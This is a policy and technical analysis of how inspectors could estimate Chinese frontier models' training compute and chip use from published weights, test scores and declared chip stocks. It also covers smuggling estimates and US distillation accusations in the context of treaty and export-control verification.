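The token count matters most because it directly affects the FLOP estimate, and the number of tokens developers train on changes fast. Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026), a vendor's analysis of DeepSeek's technical report, says that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, both more than double V3's count. An investigator who assumed that V4-Pro was trained on as many tokens as V3 would have estimated its pre-training compute at 45 percent of the right figure.

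In this case DeepSeek published the number. A developer with something to hide would publish nothing or a low number, and an investigator could not detect the lie from the weights alone. Estimates are therefore much better for honest developers than for the ones an inspectorate worries about. The investigator can still use what comparable models needed, but that only gives an estimate of what an ordinary developer would have done, which may differ from what this one did.

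Utilization doesn't change how many FLOP a training run takes, but it has a large effect on how many chips the run needs. NVIDIA claims that better software alone made training DeepSeek-V3 on its GB300 machines about six times faster in TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training program. In JAX, another framework, it reports a nearly tenfold gain over six months in tests on 256 GPUs. The latest version reaches 1,025 trillion operations a second per GPU, about 40 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak. These are a manufacturer's results, tuned by its own engineers, and a real training run also loses time to crashes and restarts. But a tenfold gain ending at 40 percent implies a starting point of around 4 percent, so a developer with poor software could have needed several times as many chips as one with good software.

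A run's utilization also depends on which number format's peak speed it is measured against. An H800 can do roughly twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed unless the developer says it trained in 8-bit. A run that achieves 35 percent of the 16-bit peak achieves only about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak, so two analysts can correctly report very different utilizations for the same run.

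DePue's 35 percent is at the top of Epoch AI's range. If Moonshot achieved only 15 percent, Kimi K3 would have taken 4,700 to 7,000 Blackwells, more than the press reported. This input is more likely to make his best estimates too low than too high.

An investigator has little besides release dates from which to estimate the length of the run. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, so if it trained one model at a time, it would have had less than six months to train K3. But the training runs could have overlapped. V4-Flash has the widest range of the five even though DeepSeek published its token count, so most of that spread must come from speed and duration. Uncertainty of a factor of 2.3 in utilization and a factor of eight in duration (three weeks to about six months) would be enough to produce it.

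Checking a FLOP threshold in a treaty would require only the token count, because a run of 10^25 operations is the same size regardless of how many chips it used or how long it took. An export investigator counting restricted chips needs all three inputs, so her estimate will be rougher.

### The computing that a final run leaves out

DePue's chip counts, like most published figures, cover only final training runs. The best-known example is the cost of about $6 million that circulated for DeepSeek-V3. At the rental price Epoch AI assumes, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the run's 2.6 million chip-hours would cost $4 million to $8 million, so the figure is plausible for one run. The Monexus (2026) points out that the $6 million figure excludes the earlier research and failed experiments behind the design, salaries, and the purchase of the machines.

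Before a company commits thousands of chips to a two-month training run, its researchers train many smaller models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings. Some full-size runs also go wrong, and the company abandons them or restarts from an earlier point. If it starts over from new random weights, the final weights contain no trace of the abandoned run, and an investigator could not tell whether the model worked on the first attempt or the fifth.

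Producing training data can also take computing, because developers now generate part of it with other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter of the model that writes it, while training on that token takes about six per active parameter of the model being trained. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, or 2 percent of V3's own final run. If the model writing the data had ten times as many active parameters and the developer discarded four out of five answers, a trillion usable tokens would take 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than all of V3's pre-training. The weights of the model trained on the data would look much the same in both cases.

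DeepSeek-V4 shows how many other models can go into producing one published model. According to Kili Technology, DeepSeek trained specialist models independently and then merged them through distillation, with ten teachers for one student. Fireworks AI, a company that sells model hosting and training, counts more than ten teachers. In its account, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the teachers would have given to each possible next token at every step. To avoid storing these long lists of probabilities, DeepSeek keeps a compact intermediate result from each teacher and recalculates the list during the student's training.

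The two companies sell services to people who train models, and both accounts draw on DeepSeek's own description. By that description, an outsider who applied the formula to V4 would count the student's pre-training but none of the specialists' training. The specialists probably share the student's base model, in which case training them took far less additional compute than training ten separate frontier models. But DeepSeek does not have to release the specialists, and without them nobody outside the company can calculate the total training compute.

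Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards correct solutions, adds computing that the standard formula misses, because published token counts normally cover only pre-training. Most of the time goes into generating attempts at problems, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 5 to 20 percent, so each operation occupies a chip for roughly two to seven times as long as in pre-training at 35 percent utilization. A company could use a modest number of FLOP on reinforcement learning and still occupy a large cluster for months, in which case the FLOP estimate would look accurate but the chip estimate would be far too low.

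An inherited base model instead makes the formula overestimate the computing a developer used. If an investigator applied the formula to Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro separately, she would probably count the same pre-training twice. If she applied it to a small firm's fine-tuned copy of K3, she would attribute a training run on thousands of Blackwells to a company that might own a dozen. The estimate therefore covers the model's whole lineage, including training by earlier developers.

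### How large is the missing part?

Developers rarely publish how their computing divides between final training runs and everything else, and nobody can recover this from the weights. DePue's estimates of hardware spending give one indirect indication. He prices a Blackwell GPU at roughly $70,000, based on a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 of them for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the five clusters in his table would together cost more than $500 million, and the largest would cost $150 million to $200 million. He thinks the companies' total spending on export-controlled GPUs is probably in the billions.

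If he is right, the hardware behind the final runs is a quarter or less of the total. But his statement is a judgement, and it compares purchases of machines, not FLOP. Companies also use their GPUs to answer customers' questions, which isn't part of developing a model. Drawing on the research firm SemiAnalysis, The Monexus makes a similar comparison for DeepSeek, between the $6 million run and a cluster worth about $1 billion. That comparison exaggerates how much computing is left out, because a cluster is used for years on many models, and the $6 million paid for only two months' use of part of it.

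The final pre-training run's share of development compute must also vary between companies. A laboratory that invents new designs spends computing on ideas that fail, much of which a company following published recipes can avoid. Chinese developers have published many of their methods, so a newcomer in 2026 may need fewer experiments per model than DeepSeek did in 2024. But specialist teacher models, generated data and reinforcement learning all reduce the final run's share. That share is probably less than half at a company working near the frontier, but the evidence here does not justify a single multiplier that an inspector could apply to every model.

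With a cautious token count, the formula gives a lower bound on the computing that went into a released model and its ancestors. This bound comes from the bottom of the range, not the best estimate, so for Kimi K3 it would be nearer 1,000 Blackwells than 3,000, and even that assumes a run no longer than a few months. The formula gives no upper limit, because a company that trained a model of V3's size could have used twice the estimated computing to develop it, or twenty times as much.

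### What a rule would have to count

The difference between the final run and development compute could decide whether a company had broken a treaty. A GB300 peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At DePue's utilization, his best estimate for Kimi K3 is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The 8,000 chips at the top of his range, running for three months at the same efficiency, would do about 5.5 × 10^25. Moonshot would not have had to declare either amount under a hypothetical threshold of 10^26 for a single training run.

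Now suppose that the rule counted all the computing spent to arrive at the model.

| Final run as a share of development compute | Implied development compute for Kimi K3 | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.8 × 10^25 | No |
| One fifth | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| One tenth | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

The shares are illustrations, and no evidence shows which row is right for Moonshot. The published weights are compatible with all three, so analyzing them could not identify the right one.

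A threshold that applied only to final training runs would be easy to check but also easy to avoid. A developer just below the threshold could move work out of the final run and into teacher models, generated data or reinforcement learning, none of which the basic formula counts. It could also train ten specialist models, each below the threshold, and merge them. Scher and Thiergart's allowance for post-training in future agreements seems sensible, because a rule based on pre-training would cover a shrinking share of the work.

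Counting all development compute would close these gaps, but inspectors would then depend on records from data centres. The weights would only let them disprove a declaration lower than the compute used in the final run alone. A company that declared its final run in full but hid nine-tenths of its development compute would pass any test based on the model.

Negotiators could make the forensic check more useful by requiring developers to declare, for each model they release, the tokens used in pre-training and reinforcement learning, the base model, the teacher models and the amount of generated data. Outsiders could then check whether the declared figures are consistent with each other and with the published files. Developers could still lie, but a false token count would also have to match the data-centre records of the chips that processed the tokens, which are harder to fake than a figure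 in a technical report.

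## Can inferred computing be checked against declared chip stocks?

Reconciliation means checking whether a treaty party's declared chips could have done the amount of computing that an investigator estimates went into one of its released models. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they compare a plant's records with the uranium it holds. If the model needed more computing than the declared chips could supply, the party must have used a source it did not declare.

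An investigator can check either the amount of computing or the type of chip used. Comparing the inferred amount with what the declared chips could supply reveals only very large discrepancies. Looking for signs that the model was trained on a type of chip the party never declared requires much less evidence, but this method stops working once the party lawfully holds even a few chips of that type.

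### A ceiling with a wide margin

The formula that converts training compute into a number of chips also works in reverse:

largest possible run = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × length of the run

Suppose a party declares 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100. Together they peak at 10^19 FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10^18 at 35 percent utilization. At that rate, they could do about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

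The party then releases a model, and the investigator estimates that its final training run took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the ceiling. If her 90 percent interval is a factor of three either way, it runs from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The ceiling is inside that interval, so she has not found a discrepancy. The whole interval would lie above the ceiling only if her estimate exceeded three times the ceiling, about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

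This rule protects honest parties but misses many dishonest ones. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can calculate how often the investigator would catch runs of different sizes.

| True size of the run | Chance that the estimate exceeds 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Equal to the ceiling | 5% |
| Twice the ceiling | 27% |
| Three times the ceiling | 50% |
| Five times the ceiling | 78% |
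| Nine times the ceiling | 95% |

An uncertainty of a factor of three either way makes the top of the interval nine times the bottom. This assumption is not pessimistic, because the ranges DePue gave for his chip counts span factors of 8 to 18.

The ceiling could also be higher, because it assumes 35 percent utilization, which is typical of a well-run cluster and not a physical limit. NVIDIA reports that its own engineers' best result was 40 percent, which would raise the ceiling to 3.1 × 10^25. At 100 percent, which nobody achieves, it would be 7.8 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues list how to calculate the best utilization a given job could reach on a given cluster as an open research problem. They want the answer for a version of compute accounting that uses power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did.

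An accused party's easiest excuse is that the run took five and a half months instead of three, since the 10,000 chips could do 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 165 days.

The investigator can reduce her error a little by adding up her computing estimates for all the models that the party trained on the same chips. If four models are of similar size and their errors are independent, a factor-of-three error on each becomes a factor of about 1.8 on the total. In practice the errors are probably related, because she will have made similar guesses about training data for all four.

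### Why a large country would pass

The test gets weaker as the declared stock grows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled computing, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a national stock of about two million. At 35 percent utilization, two million H100s could do 10^25 FLOP in about four hours. In 90 days they could do 5.4 × 10^27, enough for more than fifty runs at a hypothetical treaty threshold of 10^26.

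No country could use all its chips to train one model, because they belong to many companies and sit in many buildings, often in batches too small for frontier training. But a national total doesn't show which chips were free, so an inspector who has only that total must use the full ceiling. With her factor-of-three error, a single run would have to exceed about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP before she could call it a discrepancy.

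To lower the upper limit that declared chips place on a training run's computing, an inspector needs to know how the party divided those chips among projects. The same chips are also used to serve customers, run experiments and train other models, and each use reduces the computing that was available for the run in question. Only data-centre records contain that information. If inspectors have reliable records for every data centre, they have already done most of the work that the estimate from the model was supposed to help with.

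The quantity test is more useful against a small company or a state with few chips. Suppose a company declares 500 H100s and releases a model like Kimi K3, which took about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the best estimate. In six months, the declared chips could do about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of that. Even if the true figure were only a third of the estimate, it would be well above what the chips could do, so this would be a real discrepancy.

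The company would probably answer that it had rented the rest, which is an ordinary way to train a model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. If a treaty required companies to declare only the chips they owned, honest companies that rent would look like violators.

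### How Epoch AI counted the smuggled chips

The best public figure for undeclared computing is Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China. With 90 percent confidence, Epoch AI puts the total through the end of 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. It based this range on estimates of the flow where chips left the legal supply chain and where traders sold them in China.

For the export side, Epoch AI listed the cases of diversion that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of which come from two cases. One is a US indictment over servers made by Supermicro, and the other concerns chips that seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations might be false or exaggerated and some chips might never have reached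 China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

The size of this last step depends on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have found 25 percent of the diverted computing, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It had no data on chip smuggling, so it borrowed from estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The same cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10 percent detection rate as at 80 percent. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

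Epoch AI estimated the Chinese side by multiplying the number of traders by the number of chips each sold. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150 that year and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed that each trader sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit to 40,000 for the months in 2025 when Washington blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, because one trader reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. Epoch AI also added an allowance for buyers who imported chips without a broker. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

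Epoch AI then averaged the two results, giving the export side more weight. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the Chinese figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging such distributions pulls the median up.

Other researchers have reached similar totals, though not independently. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on their work to project a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI also took part of its trader model from them. According to Financial Express, SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, or up to 1.5 million GPUs. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that a data centre typically draws about twice as much power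 as its chips alone, so if the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, the number of GPUs would be about half as large.

### The five Blackwell clusters

DePue estimated chip counts for five training runs, which we can compare with the smuggling estimate. His best estimates add up to 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells. Epoch AI's case figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the five clusters come to roughly 16,500 to 23,000 H100-equivalents.

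| Size of the five clusters | Share of 290,000 (low) | Share of 660,000 (median) | Share of 1.6 million (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates: 16,500–23,000 H100-equivalents | 6–8% | 2.5–3.5% | 1–1.4% |
| Top of every range: 67,500 | 23% | 10% | 4% |

Smuggled chips could therefore have supplied all five clusters several times over, whichever figures we choose. This is also true if we count only Blackwells. Epoch AI estimates that traders smuggled about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, roughly half of them Blackwells. The five clusters would have needed 5 to 7 percent of those Blackwells.

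This agreement is weak evidence about where the chips came from. Clusters ten times larger would still have been below the low end of Epoch AI's range, so the comparison was very unlikely to show a mismatch. Epoch AI's count stops in December 2025, but three of the five models came out between June and October 2026 and may have used chips that arrived after the count ended. The count also leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which could have supplied all five runs without any smuggling.

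Comparing chip types is a little more informative. The B200 is the only Blackwell product in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, and its layout fits only two of the five models. Epoch AI may have used the B200 to stand for the whole generation. If it didn't, the documented cases don't explain the other three models, and rented machines or undetected shipments become more likely explanations.

### Reconciliation between two sets of records

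Checking one record against another works better when both are counts. China's customs service recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* gives the period as April 2024 to June 2025. At DePue's price of $70,000 per GPU, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 46,000 Blackwells, although many of the servers may have held older chips.

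The discrepancy is more than a factor of six, and finding it didn't require guessing at utilization or training data. It could have an innocent explanation, because customs services don't always record the origin and destination of goods the same way. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

The Megaspeed case involves the same kind of subtraction. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. Such a discrepancy shows that chips are unaccounted for but not where they went, and a gap between the computing inferred from a model and the declared chip stock would have the same limitation.

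### A chip that nobody declared

The type test avoids most of the uncertainty in the quantity test because the investigator doesn't need to know how many tokens the developer used, how well the software ran or how long the training took. Suppose a party declares only H200s and Huawei Ascends, and its newest model has a pattern that fits a chip with 148 processors. H200s have 132, so the pattern did not come from the declared Nvidia chips. One model or even a small part of one can be enough, such as the part of Kimi K2.7-Code that fits the B200 or B300.

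The finding proves access to only one undeclared chip, though. If the treaty requires parties to declare every advanced chip, that is a breach, but perhaps a trivial one. To show undeclared frontier training, the investigator must still argue that the training used the same kind of chip.

She must also rule out inherited weights and chips rented abroad. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* notes that it was illegal for Moonshot to buy Blackwells but apparently legal to rent them, at least until the proposed Remote Access Security Act takes effect.

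Lawful chip sales can make the test useless. Because the H100 and H200 leave the same pattern, a company with a few licensed H200s can attribute any Hopper result to them, even if it trained the model on thousands of smuggled H100s. If the US government licensed a small batch of B300s, the 148-processor pattern would also become much less useful.

The investigator could then combine the tests and set a ceiling for each type of chip. Suppose a company declares 300 GB300s along with a large stock of H200s and releases a model like Kimi K3 with the 152-processor pattern. In three months the GB300s could do about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the best estimate of K3's training compute, so they could not have trained the model alone. But the company could reply that it used the GB300s only to create the starting values and trained the model on its H200s, and the investigator could not disprove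 this from the surviving starting values.

### What developers disclose now

A type test checks a developer's statement about which chips trained the model, and few developers make such a statement. In June 2026, Hugging Face published what it believes is the first systematic audit of these statements. A program searched each model's page, any linked research paper and any linked code for signs of a particular chip maker, and a language model judged the unclear cases. The audit found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, about 41 percent, and no usable sign for most of the rest.

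Even the 1,581 are not all declarations. The program counted any strong mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as evidence of Nvidia chips, but such a mention may only mean that the code can run on them. Its list of Nvidia product names stops at the H200, so the audit doesn't show how many developers admit to using Blackwells. It may also have missed some disclosures, because some companies mention their chips only in Chinese-language announcements. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory Hugging Face found whose training documents named Huawei's Ascend chips.

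Training hardware is no better documented for closed models. Hugging Face notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists it for only 38 percent of them. The share disclosed by developers themselves is probably lower, since some entries come from other sources.

A few companies do make testable claims. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes an advertisement from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, saying it trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips. Zhipu has published the model, so anyone can search it for an Nvidia pattern. A match would contradict the advertisement, unless Zhipu had reused older weights. Finding no match would support the claim only weakly.

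In the Blackwell study, US export law took the place of a declaration. Nobody had told an inspectorate that DeepSeek or Moonshot held only Hopper chips, but no Blackwell licence had been reported for either company. The Commerce Department keeps the licence records and could check whether one was issued without asking any company.

The public has only estimates of chip quantities. Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that it calculates total sales for each chip maker and divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It puts a significant minority of the chips under "Other", a category that could easily include an undeclared cluster.

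### What a useful declaration would contain

The most useful declarations about individual models, such as token counts and base models, need a matching account of the chips. The table lists items that would make both tests more precise.

| Item in the declaration | What an examiner could do with it |
|---|---|
| Chips at each site, by exact product and number of active processors | Calculate a ceiling for each type and compare types with a model's pattern |
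| Dates when chips arrived, moved or left service | Calculate the ceiling for the months of a particular run |
| Computing rented from others and to others | Check one party's account against the other's |
| Chips used for initialization and for each stage of training, with dates | Test the claim that a different chip only created the starting values |
| Seed and software version used for initialization | Regenerate the starting values directly |

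Disclosing the seed would be almost no burden to a developer. DePue needed matches well above 8 sigma because he had tried so many combinations. An examiner given the seed and chip would make only one attempt, so a match of 4 or 5 sigma would be convincing. She could therefore confirm the declaration even for models whose starting values had barely survived training. A false seed would fail the test on any model with intact rows.

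Rented computing is harder to cover because it involves companies in several countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use computing without a know-your-customer scheme, which would require cloud providers to identify their clients. Inspectors could then check a developer's declaration of rented computing against the provider's bills.

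Declarations would also need frequent updates. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A party whose purchases grew at that pace would be adding chips about two and a half times as fast after a year, so an old declaration would soon understate how much computing it could do and cause false alarms. A dishonest party could also explain an undeclared cluster as a recent purchase it had not yet reported. Monthly reports of chip deliveries would make that excuse harder to use.

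Governments and companies will not want to reveal exactly how many chips they have and where. Baker and colleagues prefer declarations made with technology that keeps the details confidential. A simpler arrangement might be enough for the type test. Each party could deposit a sealed list of its chips with an agreed third party, who would open it only if an examiner reported a pattern suggesting a particular type of chip. The third party would then disclose only whether that type was on the list for the relevant date.

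## Does an unexpectedly capable model point to hidden computing?

The formula for training compute uses a token count, which a dishonest developer can understate, but an investigator can measure a model's test scores without relying on the developer. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and each year developers need less compute to reach a given score. She can therefore roughly predict a model's training compute from its scores and release date. If a model scores far higher than its declared compute would predict, undeclared compute is one possible explanation.

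### From test scores to FLOP

Researchers test models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, often within a year or two, so comparing models over longer periods requires a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score as well as possible. The original GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

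They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. The computing needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls about sixfold each year, a factor of e^(0.297/0.168).

The equation also predicts the size of the anomaly a false declaration would cause. Suppose a party trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and declares 8 × 10^25. The hidden computing raises the model's capability by 0.168 × ln(3.75), or 0.22. Nine months of progress in methods would raise it by the same amount. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 of each other, so even a violation of this size could be mistaken for the work of a slightly better engineering team.

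### How much computing a latecomer needs

Estimates of how fast required compute falls each year vary widely. The earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The paper covered only pre-training and used data through 2023.

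*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead estimated how quickly the minimum computing needed to match a given score falls after a developer first reaches it. The estimate was a factor of 16 per year with one averaging method and about 60 with another. The researcher's best guess was 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

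Suppose a developer releases a model that matches a year-old one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much training compute an investigator would expect under each estimate.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | Expected training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3 times | 3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
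| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1 to 50 times | 10^26 to 2 × 10^24 |
| MIRI post, median | 16 times | 6 × 10^24 |
| MIRI post, weighted average | about 60 times | 2 × 10^24 |
| MIRI post, researcher's 80 percent interval | 2 to 200 times | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^23 |

If the developer declared 2 × 10^24 FLOP, an investigator who used the factor of 3 would suspect it of hiding more than 90% of its computing, while one who used a factor of 60 would see nothing odd.

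The catch-up rate is fairer for a developer that follows others, because the investigator needs to know the least compute an honest follower could have used. But the MIRI researcher deliberately counted distilled models, while Ho and colleagues excluded them because distillation distorts the link between a model's own training compute and its capability. The catch-up rate of 60 therefore already allows for some distillation, so an investigator who uses it should not count distillation again as a separate explanation.

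All of these figures are uncertain. Ho and colleagues derived k from just three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by close to a factor of ten. A critic commenting on the MIRI post objected that its results varied too widely between score levels to be reliable. In the main analysis, they ranged from a factor of 2 a year to nearly 30,000. The same critic agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up.

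The researcher and the critic also forecast how much computing the most efficient developer would need by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Their central guesses were close, at 1.9 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the researcher's 80 percent interval spanned a factor of 100 and the critic's a factor of about 17.

A check based on an interval that wide would miss a large understatement of training compute. A developer that matched the year-old model could use 10^25 FLOP and declare a twentieth of that, and the declared figure would still fall just inside the researcher's 80 percent interval.

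A narrower interval would lead investigators to accuse honest developers. The MIRI post compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 3 a year, the newer model should have needed about half as much as the older one. An investigator relying on that rate would have accused Alibaba of hiding four-fifths of the newer model's training compute.

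Ho and colleagues found a similar reason for caution when they tested whether their scale could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend it for flagging cases for further investigation. Flagging a single suspicious model is presumably harder than detecting an acceleration.

### The GPT-5 counterexample

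In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less computing to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to make models reason at length before answering, and extra post-training became much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques could cut pre-training computing by roughly a factor of ten without loss of performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training.

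The capability equation would have greatly overestimated the computing used to train GPT-5. GPT-5 is 0.56 above GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, a gain that would take about 28 times as much computing with unchanged methods. The models came out about half a year apart, so if better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of six a year, GPT-5 would have needed about 11 times as much as GPT-4.5. An inspector who trusted the equation would have concluded that OpenAI had hidden more than 90% of GPT-5's training.

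The final training run is only part of the computing used to develop a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more development compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An unexpectedly capable model can therefore reflect ordinary experiments that no rule required the company to declare.

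Ordinary capabilities do not rule out hidden computing either. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used far more computing than GPT-4 without clearly beating its rivals. A state that hid a large but inefficient training run would produce a model with unremarkable scores, so nobody would see an anomaly.

### Better data and leaked questions

An unexpectedly capable model may simply be the result of better methods. An investigator can partly check this, because the published files reveal a model's design, and she could train small models with that design to see how efficient it is. Training data is much harder to check because developers rarely publish it, and Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

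Another innocent explanation is benchmark contamination, where test questions and their answers end up in the training text. The model may then repeat answers it has seen. Commenters on the MIRI post suggested that the catch-up estimates might be too high because of contamination and because newer developers tend to tune their models for popular benchmarks.

Contamination is the easiest of these explanations to test, at least for open-weight models. After the model's release, the examiner writes new questions as hard as the original ones and tests her own copy of the model on them. If its score drops much more than the scores of comparable models, contamination is likely. She also has to fix how long each model may reason before answering, because a model that uses more computing on each answer can look as if it had more training. The test would not expose a developer that trained heavily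 on one type of question, because its model really would be better at that type, including new questions.

Government evaluations could supply some of the scores. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. It measured their performance, what they cost to use, how well they resisted hijacking and misuse, and how much they repeated Chinese government narratives. The cost of using a model has little to do with the computing that went into training it. An investigator could therefore use CAISI's performance results to compare capability, but would need training compute figures from another source.

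### The distillation claims

Distillation is the alternative explanation that matters most for Chinese models, because American companies and agencies have publicly accused their developers of it. Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of the computing used to train the teacher model.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

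| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Stated link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, computer use, reasoning with tools | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its product plans |

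The MiniMax case is the most informative, because Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Most of the evidence Anthropic describes comes from its own records of accounts and requests, although it says industry partners sometimes saw the same behaviour on their platforms. It reports no tests of the Chinese models themselves, and outsiders cannot check the records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the findings in its post to argue for export controls.

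Also in February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April, the White House's Michael Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

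In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models for Kimi K2 and K3.

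According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also criticizes DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure for leaving out the cost of the distilled data. This criticism is weaker for the original DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, because only data collected before then could have helped train it. CyberScoop lists Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, so part of the accusation must concern later DeepSeek versions.

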